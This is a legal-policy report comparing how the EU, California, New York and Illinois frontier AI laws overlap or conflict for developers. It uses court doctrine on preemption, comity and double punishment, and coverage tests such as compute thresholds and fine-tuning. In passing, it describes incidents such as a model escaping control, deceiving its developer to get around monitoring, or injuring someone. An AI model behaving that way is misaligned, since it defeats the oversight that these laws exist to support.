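# Duplicate and conflicting duties for developers under several frontier AI laws

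## The frontier AI laws a developer may face at once

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They mainly address severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without a person directing it, or escaping its developer's control. They cover only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which usually offer the same model in many countries at once. A developer in San Francisco that sells access to one model in Berlin, New York and Chicago will soon have to follow four sets of rules for it, from the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. If the model causes a disaster, the company may have to report the same event to all four governments.

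Whether such a company can satisfy all these laws with one safety framework and one reporting process depends on where the laws repeat one another, where they differ, and whether obeying one ever means breaking another or creating legal risk under it. It also depends on the date. As of 4 December 2026, California's duties already apply, and so do the EU's, except for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. New York's duties and most of Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027.

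### The laws, their regulators and their dates

The EU AI Act is a general law on artificial intelligence, and one part of it covers the models on which companies build chatbots and other products. The strictest duties in that part fall on providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The regulator is the AI Office, a body inside the European Commission. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the duties apply from 2 August 2025, and the AI Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for existing ones. The AI Office can therefore already act on a breach involving a recently released model. The duties do not yet bind for models that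 were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, because Article 111(3) of the Act gives their developers until 2 August 2027 to comply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Developers submit incident reports and summaries of internal risk to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a secure portal, which members of the public can also use to report incidents (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Developers publish their safety frameworks and release reports on their own websites, and SB 53 does not require them to send copies to the office.

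New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, became law in December 2025, and the legislature rewrote it in March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can write its own rules, and the statute lists some it might consider, including one requiring developers to submit their frameworks. Developers' duties in New York could therefore grow after January 2027 without another legislative vote.

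Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Section 99 puts the Act into effect on 1 January 2027, but Section 10 delays two duties, the safety framework and the yearly independent audit, until 1 January 2028. The Act sets no later date for release reports, incident reports or summaries of internal risk, so those duties start in 2027.

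During 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's release report to summarise the risk assessments made under its framework, but does not yet require the developer to have a framework. This gap should matter little, since a large developer needs a framework under Californian law anyway. Developers file their Illinois documents with the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and incident reports also go to the Attorney General.

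The same companies can be subject to rules in South Korea and China. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of very large models to manage risks, and the Ministry of Science and ICT oversees the Act. In China, measures in force since August 2023 require many public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, though no single statute covers frontier models.

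### What the laws require

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares six American state bills with the EU's rules, an international set of company commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. Four measures appear in all of them: a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Compliance teams think in terms of documents and recipients, so a list of five duties is more useful to them.

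A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and manages severe risks. The state laws call it a frontier AI framework and list ten topics for it, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The state laws require a framework only from a "large frontier developer", which is a developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in its comparison of the four laws that a company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, and that California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million for repeat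 violations.

The report at release describes one model. In the three states it is called a "transparency report", and the developer must publish it by the day it deploys the model. It gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages, and a large developer adds summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Companies already publish long documents of this kind, called "system cards" or "model cards", and all three states accept those.

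State and EU laws require developers to report certain incidents to the government. The states call these "critical safety incidents". They include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU uses the term "serious incident", which covers a different and in places much wider list of harms, including damage to fundamental rights and to the environment. Developers have between one and fifteen days to report, depending on the law and the harm.

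Large developers must send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, whether or not they have released those models. For example, a developer may use a new model for its own coding and research, where no customer sees what it does. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. METR's comparison lists no periodic summary of this kind for the EU.

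The laws differ most on outside checks of a developer's work. California and New York leave the choice to the company, which only has to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part. The EU's Code of Practice expects independent evaluators to test a new model unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already assessed. Illinois will require a yearly audit, which METR stresses is procedural. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and published what it had to, but the Act does not direct the auditor to judge whether the models are safe.

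| Duty | EU AI Act with the Code of Practice (binds now for models on the EU market since 2 August 2025) | California SB 53 (binds now) | New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | To the AI Office; public summary only where needed to assess or mitigate risk | On the developer's website | On the developer's website, "in detail" | On the developer's website, from 1 January 2028 |
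| Report at release | Model report to the AI Office before the model goes on the EU market | Transparency report on the website | Transparency report on the website | Transparency report on the website, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident reports | To the AI Office | To the Office of Emergency Services | To the office in the Department of Financial Services | To the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General |
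| Summaries of risk from internal use | No separate periodic summary | Every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, to the same office | Every three months, to the Emergency Management Agency |
| Outside checking | Independent evaluators for new models, with exceptions | Disclosure of any third-party role | Disclosure of any third-party role | Disclosure of any third-party role; yearly audit from 1 January 2028 |

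Some duties fall outside these five. New York and Illinois bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file naming its owners and contact people. SB 53's provisions on developers' disclosures require no such registration. New York and Illinois also charge the developer a share of the cost of running the law. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so METR slightly oversimplifies when it describes New York's law as the "same as" California's with a fuller framework and faster incident reports.

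### The status of the Code of Practice

The EU column of the table describes what a company does if it follows the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The Act's own list of requirements is shorter. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counts four obligations in Article 55(1): evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The framework and the model report come from the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which turns those obligations into working procedures.

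Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with comments from more than a thousand other parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to METR.

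A company that declines to sign the code is still bound by the Act. Under Article 55, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The European Commission's *Article 53* has the same rule for the lighter duties that cover all general-purpose models. So Meta has the same four obligations as Google, but without a list of measures that the Commission has already called adequate.

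Signing the Code gives a developer a strong position, though probably not immunity. In its invitation to sign, the European Commission promised to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and offered them more predictability and less paperwork. CSET goes further and describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that adheres to the Code complies with the Act. Under Article 53(4), however, providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, while the presumption of conformity attaches to harmonised standards.

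### Similar texts, separate duties

The laws are similar because legislators largely wrote down what the biggest developers already did, and because Illinois then modelled its Act on those of California and New York, as the law firm Morrison Foerster observes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislative findings, reproduced in AGORA's database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), share a sentence with New York's about the frameworks that companies had adopted voluntarily.

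Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. This is fair for the definitions, since the three states describe catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in almost the same words. The description fits less well once the EU is included. CSIS finds that governments have converged on how to govern a model but still disagree about what to govern, with the EU covering more models, risks and harms than any state law.

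Developers must also file separately under each law, even when the laws use similar wording. The New York and Illinois Acts both provide that their duties apply in addition to duties under other law. All three state laws have an equivalence clause, which lets a developer satisfy a state duty by meeting a designated federal standard, but none of these clauses extends to another state's law or to the EU's. An incident report that California has accepted therefore does not satisfy the reporting duties in New York or Illinois.

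### Four possible outcomes

When two of these laws apply to the same model or event, four outcomes are possible, and the same two laws can produce different outcomes for different duties.

When two laws require the same thing, compliance is easy because one act or document, sent to each recipient, satisfies both. For example, the three states list the same seven items for the basic part of the release report, from the model's release date to the restrictions on its use, so one page on the company's website can cover them all.

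Two laws have a compatible difference when their requirements differ but a developer can meet both, either by following the stricter one or by doing what each requires. New York requires a new disclosure statement every two years, and Illinois requires one every year. A company that renews both every January complies with both laws, though with some extra paperwork.

In a true conflict, obeying one law requires breaking another. For example, a state might require a developer to publish part of its safety report that a foreign law requires it to keep secret. The state laws let a developer redact published documents to comply with "any federal or state law", which should resolve most conflicts within the United States. That wording does not cover foreign law, so the developer would have to justify the redaction on another permitted ground, such as trade secrets or public safety, or choose which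 law to break.

Knock-on liability arises when obeying one law creates evidence or legal risk under another. It is harder to spot because no law forbids the company to comply. For example, a developer might tell the public that a safeguard worked, then a month later send the AI Office a frank account of its failure. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The frank account breaks no law, but if it reached California's Attorney General, it could help to show that the company knew its public statement was wrong when it made it.

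## How courts tell duplicate rules from conflicting ones

Courts have dealt with overlapping rules for decades, mostly in cases about food, medicine, beer and insurance. The judge usually decides only whether two rules conflict so badly that one must give way. If they don't, the company must obey both, whether the second rule copies the first or adds a costly new task.

The test depends on who made the two rules.

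| Who made the rules | What a judge decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| The US government and a US state | Whether a company can obey both, and whether the state rule blocks what Congress set out to do | The federal rule displaces the state rule |
| Two US states | Whether a state favours its own businesses, or burdens trade between states far more than it helps its residents | The court strikes down that state's rule |
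| The US and the EU, in a US court | Whether one law requires what the other forbids | The court may decline to apply US law |
| Two authorities inside the EU | Whether a company faces a second punishment for the same facts, and whether good reasons justify it | The second authority may have to drop its case |

### Federal law against state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state rule can't be enforced where it conflicts with a federal one. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can declare preemption in a statute, but judges also find it when the statute doesn't mention it. One ground for finding it is impossibility, meaning nobody could obey both rules.

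The standard example is the Supreme Court's avocado case, *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963). Avocados picked too early shrivel or turn rubbery instead of ripening, and shoppers cannot easily spot them. Since 1925 California had banned the sale of avocados with less than 8% oil by weight. The federal rules for south Florida, which dated from 1954, used picking dates, sizes and weights rather than oil content, so some Florida avocados met the federal standard but failed California's.

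The growers argued that a federal certificate of maturity should be enough. The Court disagreed, because the federal dates set only the earliest day for picking. Growers could leave the fruit on the tree longer, and the trial court had found that the varieties they sold in California reached 8% oil while still in prime condition. By contrast, the Court said, nobody could obey both rules if federal law banned marketing avocados with more than 7% oil and California banned any with less than 8%.

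Two minimums are compatible because a company can satisfy both by meeting the higher one. Complying with both laws is impossible only when one sets a maximum below the other's minimum. Most duties in the frontier AI laws are minimums, such as publishing at least certain items or reporting by a set deadline. A compliance team looking for true conflicts should start with the rarer rules that forbid a disclosure.

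Sometimes a company could obey both laws, but only with someone else's help. In the Supreme Court case *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), two women developed a severe neurological disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems. They sued the manufacturers under state law for giving too weak a warning. Federal law required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label, so the manufacturers could not strengthen the warning on their own, but they admitted that they could have asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help change both labels.

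The Court found impossibility anyway, by five votes to four. The majority asked whether a company could "independently do under federal law what state law requires of it". It reasoned that hardly any conflict would count otherwise, because a company can always ask an agency to rewrite its rules or ask Congress to change the law. The Court had allowed a similar lawsuit against a brand-name drug maker in 2009 because makers of brand-name drugs could strengthen their own warnings without waiting for approval. The majority acknowledged that the difference would make little sense to the two women.

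The same reasoning would help an AI developer that needed a federal agency's permission to obey a state law. Suppose a state required a company to publish certain results about biological weapons, but a federal security rule barred it from publishing them without an agency's clearance. The company could claim impossibility without first proving that the agency would have refused clearance. The redaction clauses in the current state laws should prevent this conflict.

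A company can also avoid almost any conflict between laws by no longer selling the product. In the case that became the Supreme Court's *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013), a jury awarded Karen Bartlett more than $21 million under New Hampshire law after a skin reaction to a generic painkiller left her disfigured and nearly blind. The manufacturer could not change the drug's chemistry, and federal law barred it from changing the label. The appeals court held that the company could still have obeyed both state and federal law by not selling the drug.

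The Supreme Court rejected this argument, again by five votes to four. In every earlier case where it had found impossibility, the company could have avoided the conflict by leaving the market, so accepting the argument would have meant that the doctrine almost never applied. The majority also refused to treat paying damages as a way of complying.

Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that complying with both state and federal law was not literally impossible, because a company can stay out of the state or pay the penalty. He thought a judge should instead consider how much either choice would harm the federal scheme. He found no convincing reason to think that losing this drug in New Hampshire would do serious harm.

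Under the majority's view, if a state AI rule made it impossible for a developer to obey federal law, the state could not defend the rule by saying that the developer could switch off its model there. The majority set aside the rare case in which a law directly requires a company to withdraw a product.

Breyer's approach points to the other ground, obstacle preemption, in which a company can obey both rules but the state rule still blocks the full purposes of Congress. The Court found no obstacle in the avocado case. The federal statute provided for minimum standards that could vary by region, and a committee of Florida growers and handlers drafted the picking dates. The Court contrasted this with a federal tobacco law that called for "uniform" and "official" standards, which it had already held to displace state rules.

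A state law can be an obstacle to federal law even when a company can easily comply with both. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a state-law claim that a car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems so that a mix of them would reach the roads. Honda could have satisfied both laws by installing an airbag, but a state duty to do so would have removed that choice.

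The obstacle test is harder to predict because it depends on what judges think Congress or an agency was trying to achieve. Both tests require a federal rule to compare with the state one, so federal efforts to displace state AI laws will depend on what Congress or an agency manages to put into law.

### State law against state law

No state's law outranks another's. When California and New York make different demands, a company usually has to rely on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate trade between the states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not interfere too much with that trade, even where Congress has passed no law.

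The broadest version of this idea appears in the Supreme Court's *Healy v. The Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut residents were driving to neighbouring states to buy cheaper beer, so Connecticut required brewers to swear that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island at that moment. A Massachusetts law locked brewers into their posted prices for a month, so a brewer setting its February price in Massachusetts was also capping its March price in Connecticut.

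The Court struck the law down. It held that a state may not control business that takes place wholly outside its borders, and that judges should consider how a law interacts with other states' laws and what would happen if many states passed the same one. It added that no state may make an out-of-state merchant seek its approval before doing business elsewhere.

An AI company could base an argument on this language. New York will require summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and much of that use takes place in California. If fifty states did the same, each with its own form, the burden would grow quickly. The company could not object on prior-approval grounds, though, because New York's disclosure statement is a condition for operating a frontier model in the state, and New York does not vet models before their release elsewhere.

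The Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) considerably weakened this argument. Californian voters had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farms in other states. The pork producers conceded that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farms alike, but argued that a state almost never has the power to control business beyond its borders.

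The Court rejected that rule. It read *Healy* and two earlier price cases as cases about discrimination, in which a state tried to protect its own businesses from outside competitors. Denning (2023) concludes in the subtitle of his article *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* that "Extraterritoriality Is Dead". This goes slightly further than the decision, since the Court also said that judges must sometimes settle where one state's authority ends and another's begins.

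The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an even-handed law if its burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. This claim also failed, although five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges had no way to compare higher pork prices with the moral value of treating pigs better. The other four wanted to send the case back to the lower court, according to the Federalist Society's summary. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of those four, wrote a separate opinion listing other parts of the Constitution that might limit such laws, including the clause that makes states respect one another's laws and judgments.

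A challenge to New York's or Illinois's AI law would therefore be difficult. Most of the companies these laws cover have their headquarters in California, but the pork case suggests that a heavy burden on out-of-state companies does not amount to discrimination. A stronger argument would be that a duty to report on internal use reaches activity with no sale in the state, whereas California regulated pork sold in its own shops.

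A company would have a stronger case if two states' laws directly contradicted each other. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks, while Arkansas required straight ones. A truck could not legally cross both states without stopping to change its mudguards, and the Court struck down the Illinois rule. No two duties in the three state AI laws contradict each other in this way.

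### One country's law against another's

US and EU courts cannot strike down each other's laws, including state laws such as California's. A judge can only decide whether to limit the application of their own country's law out of respect for foreign law, a principle called comity.

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993). The Court recounted that nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused insurers of conspiring to change the terms of standard commercial policies. Some defendants were London reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. According to *Conflict, Balancing of Interests, and the Exercise of Jurisdiction to Prescribe*, the plaintiffs said the group had agreed to end "long-tail" cover, which pays for events during the policy period even if the claim comes years later. The London firms argued that British law already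 regulated their business and allowed what they had done.

Five justices let the case proceed because British law had not required the reinsurers to do what they did. In their view, the only substantial question was whether there was a "true conflict" between American and foreign law, and a foreign law that merely permits conduct does not create one. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* explains that the majority limited dismissal on grounds of comity to cases where foreign law required conduct that US law prohibited.

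Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, thought this far too narrow. Britain had its own system for regulating reinsurance and a strong interest in applying it to firms in London. He would have weighed such interests first to decide whether Congress meant the American statute to reach this conduct. The federal government had proposed an intermediate test, which would also have found a conflict if the defendants would have frustrated a foreign government's clearly stated policy by acting differently. That is close to the obstacle test courts use for conflicts between federal and state law.

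A company may also have a defence, called foreign sovereign compulsion, if a foreign government ordered it to act as it did. In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), a federal court in Delaware accepted this defence from oil companies that had refused to supply a refiner because Venezuela forbade the sales. But companies have to show that the order was real. When Chinese makers of vitamin C said that their government had made them fix prices, the Supreme Court held in 2018 that American judges should consider the Chinese government's account respectfully but need not accept it as conclusive. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 after finding that Chinese law did require the price-fixing.

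The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned in much the same way in *Wood Pulp* (1988). It upheld the use of European competition law against American exporters whose cartel was exempt from US antitrust law. The court saw no contradiction, because US law allowed export cartels but did not require them.

An AI developer therefore could not withhold its safety framework in California just because the EU's Code of Practice often allows it to stay private. It would need an EU rule that forbade publication. Even then, it would be arguing by analogy, since *Hartford Fire* was about a federal statute and SB 53 is a state one.

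### Two punishments for the same facts in the EU

Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bars authorities from trying or punishing a company again for an offence after a final acquittal or conviction in the EU. The Court of Justice extends this rule to severe administrative fines as well as criminal cases. The protection applies when the facts are the same, even if two laws describe the offence differently.

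Belgium's postal regulator fined the national postal company €2.3 million over a rebate scheme that treated some customers unfairly. Before a court annulled that fine, the Belgian competition authority fined the company more than €37 million for abusing its market power through the same rebates. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice held that two such proceedings are permissible if they pursue different legitimate aims and clear rules let the company foresee both. The authorities must also coordinate and act within a short time of each other, and the combined penalties must fit the seriousness of the offence.

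The Court decided *Nordzucker* on the same day. German and Austrian competition authorities had both pursued sugar producers, relying partly on the same phone call about the Austrian market. Both were enforcing the EU's ban on cartels, so they could not claim to have different aims. Austria could proceed only if the German decision had not already covered the cartel's effects in Austria.

An AI developer is more likely to be in bpost's position. If its model broke into another company's systems and exposed personal data, the AI Office could act on systemic risk and a national authority could act on data protection. Because these aims differ, the developer could be fined twice if the authorities coordinated properly.

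The rule does not protect developers from a Californian penalty followed by a European one. In *Showa Denko* (2006), the Court of Justice let the European Commission fine a cartel member that authorities outside Europe had already punished. The American ban on double jeopardy would not help much either, because it covers criminal punishment and the state AI laws impose civil penalties.

### A 72-hour deadline and a 15-day deadline

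California already requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Starting 1 January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours. Suppose a developer discovers in February 2027 that a model has escaped its control and injured someone.

The developer can obey both laws by reporting to both states on the second day. California's 15 days are a maximum, so the developer may report earlier, just as a Florida grower could pick fruit after the earliest permitted date. Meeting both deadlines would be impossible only if California barred companies from reporting, or from telling anyone else, before the fifteenth day.

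The outcome would be the same if the 15-day rule were federal, because New York's shorter deadline would normally serve the same purpose of warning officials about dangerous incidents. The developer would have an argument only if Congress had deliberately chosen 15 days, for example to protect a period of quiet investigation, as federal regulators deliberately preserved a choice of restraints in *Geier*.

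New York's deadline applies equally to companies based in New York and elsewhere, and it does not control what a company files in California. The cost of preparing a report 12 days sooner is unlikely to count as a substantial burden on trade. If California's 15-day rule belonged to another country, an American judge would find no true conflict, because that country would not require the company to wait 15 days before filing. The EU's rule on double punishment would not matter, since a company that files two reports has not been punished.

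If the developer reports to both states on the tenth day, it breaks New York's law but obeys California's. Complying with California's law is not a defence in New York. The two deadlines are different but compatible, and the developer should report within 72 hours to meet both.

### Costs and legal risk outside the tests

Reporting quickly still costs money. The developer needs staff who can investigate and write at any hour, and it may need several versions of the report for different governments. Courts don't count these costs when they decide whether it is impossible to comply with both rules. When the Court decided that Florida's growers could wait for their avocados to develop more oil, it did not consider what waiting would cost them. It treated the burden on trade as a separate issue and sent it back for a new trial because there was too little evidence. When the rules come from different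 states, judges can consider costs, but the pork producers' defeat shows how hard it is to win on costs alone.

Courts don't give duplicate rules special treatment either. The Supreme Court noted in the avocado case that it had upheld state laws with almost exactly the same aims as federal ones. A company cannot ask a judge to excuse it from a second filing because the first contained the same facts. Only a legislature or a regulator can waive the second filing, for example through an equivalence clause.

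The tests also miss liability that can arise from obeying both laws. When a developer reports an incident to New York after 72 hours, it may still be guessing about the cause, and its report to California 12 days later may contradict the first even though both were honest. An injured person's lawyer could use the change against the company, but no court would find that the two reporting laws conflict, because the developer obeyed both.

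Of these tests, only the one in *bpost* requires authorities to consider the combined burden they place on a company. It applies only in the EU and to punishments, so it does not cover paperwork requirements.

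## Which models and activities each law covers

Two laws can conflict over a model only if both cover it, so a developer has to determine which laws apply before it compares deadlines or drafts reports. The four laws define their coverage differently, and four hypothetical companies show how much these differences matter.

- Marlow sells access in Europe and the United States to a model it trained with 3×10^25 operations. Its revenue last year was $2 billion.
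- Dunmore sells access in the same places to a model trained with 2×10^26 operations. It had $300 million in revenue last year and no parent company.
- Harrow, a technology company with $40 billion in revenue, trained a 2×10^26 model that only its own staff use, for coding and research. It has offices in California, New York and Illinois.
- Finch, with $800 million in revenue, downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published. The original developer used 1.5×10^26 operations. Finch trained the model further on its own data with another 10^24, which is called fine-tuning, and sells the result in Europe and the United States.

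The table assumes that all this happens in February 2027, when all four laws will be in force.

| Company | EU AI Act (binds now) | California (binds now) | New York (from 1 January 2027) | Illinois (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow, 3×10^25, on sale | Notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission grants an exemption | None | None | None |
| Dunmore, 2×10^26, $300 million revenue | Same as Marlow | Basic release report, incident reports, no misleading statements about risk, whistleblower rules | Same as California, without whistleblower rules | Same as California |
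| Harrow, 2×10^26, internal use only | Probably none while the model stays internal | Safety framework, summaries of internal risk, incident reports, no misleading statements, whistleblower rules | As California without whistleblower rules, plus a disclosure statement, if the model is developed or operating partly in New York | Summaries of internal risk, incident reports, no misleading statements, whistleblower rules; disclosure statement if the model is developed or operated partly in Illinois; framework and audit from 2028 |
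| Finch, fine-tuned open-weight model | None as a model provider | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none, though the wording is looser |

### The EU presumption at 10^25

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Marlow and Dunmore both exceed that threshold. Dunmore's modest revenue makes no difference because the presumption has no revenue test.

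A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies usually learn this before they meet the threshold, because they plan their computing long before they use it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore call for them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If Dunmore decides on 1 March to run 2×10^26 operations, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, perhaps months before it has a model to sell. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the company arrived at it. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its computing use in case the total exceeds it.

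With the notice, Marlow can argue that its model should be exempt. It carries the burden of proving, with benchmark results or forecasts, that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. Marlow has a reasonable case, since the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level and considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A model at three times the threshold looks less advanced once competitors have trained models with ten or a hundred times as much computing. Safeguards don't help Marlow's case, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model still poses systemic risk even with good safeguards. Marlow's duties continue until the Commission tells it that its arguments have been accepted.

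The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the top models. The duties start when the company learns of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months. If a company doesn't notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company.

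The state laws contain no power like this. A model trained with 9×10^25 operations stays outside all three laws however dangerous it turns out to be, unless a legislature changes the definition.

### The states' two tests

Marlow has $2 billion in revenue, but none of the three state laws covers it because it has no model above the 10^26 threshold that defines a "frontier model." The $500 million revenue threshold only divides developers of frontier models into two tiers, and those in the lower tier have fewer duties.

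Dunmore is in the lower tier. Under AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), it must publish the basic part of the release report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish a framework or send summaries of internal risk. New York and Illinois divide developers the same way, and neither requires Dunmore to file a disclosure statement.

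The lighter duties also lack the usual fines, because the penalty clauses in California, New York and Illinois name only large frontier developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes California's clause in full. Dunmore could skip its release report without facing those penalties, although the omission might still count against it in a lawsuit. The EU has no lighter tier for Dunmore, which owes the same systemic-risk duties there as Google. In California, Dunmore owes little more than a model card and an incident report when something goes badly wrong.

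The revenue test counts gross revenue from any business, not just AI. It includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that have the same controlling owner. A lab with no sales would be a large developer if Harrow owned it. The revenue of a minority investor without control doesn't count.

Because the test is based on the previous year, a company can change tiers overnight. If Dunmore earns $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028 and needs a framework on its website that day. None of the three laws gives it a grace period for the framework, but Illinois allows 90 days before the audit requirement begins.

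### How each law counts later training

Developers now use a lot of computing on a model after its first large training run, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results). All four laws count this computing when the original developer does the work. The state laws add the computing from the original run to that from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Commission similarly treats everything a provider does after the first run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

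If Marlow spent another 8×10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1×10^26 and the model would become a frontier model in all three states. Marlow would then need a safety framework in California and New York, and a release report when it offers the new version to customers. In the EU, the new version would still count as the same model, with the same duties as before.

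A company that changes someone else's model faces a different test in the EU. It becomes a provider itself if the change uses more than one-third of the computing used for the original. For Finch's starting model, the threshold is 5×10^25 operations, and Finch used a fiftieth of that. The original developer's own changes never meet this test because they always belong to the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

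When a modifier cannot find out how much computing the original model used, substitute thresholds apply, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts the threshold for models with systemic risk at one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations. If the original developer had not disclosed its figure, Finch's threshold would be fifteen times lower. Finch would still be under it, but a company that used 10^25 operations to modify the same model would be a provider only if the original figure was undisclosed.

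Sources disagree about how firm the one-third test is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a broader test of whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under that test, using more than a third of the computing only creates a presumption. The difference matters for safety because a company can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing, and the broader test would give the Commission a better argument against a company that did so. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

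A company that modifies a model has to provide paperwork, such as technical documentation and the summary of training data, only for the modification. Orrick and the Commission's FAQ both describe a modifier's duties as limited in this way, but the limit does not apply to a company whose changes to a model with systemic risk pass the threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, that company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. The guidelines also list such a modification among the events that require a notice.

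The state laws have no one-third test, and whether they cover Finch depends on how a court reads a definition. Finch's model took 1.51×10^26 operations in total, so it is a frontier model if the original run counts. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the amount of computing power that makes a model a frontier model. Finch itself used less than 1% of the total, so it should fall outside both laws.

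The Illinois General Assembly dropped those words. Its Act covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model, and those specifications include the original run. The state's Attorney General could argue that Finch qualifies, and since Finch earns more than $500 million, it would owe a framework and a yearly audit from 2028. Finch probably has the better argument, because the wider reading would make anyone who adjusted a large open-weight model on a rented computer a frontier developer, and nothing in the Act suggests that the legislature wanted that.

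### Release, internal use and place

The EU's duties apply to providers, meaning companies that place a model on the EU market. A company does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Providing access over the internet counts. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market.

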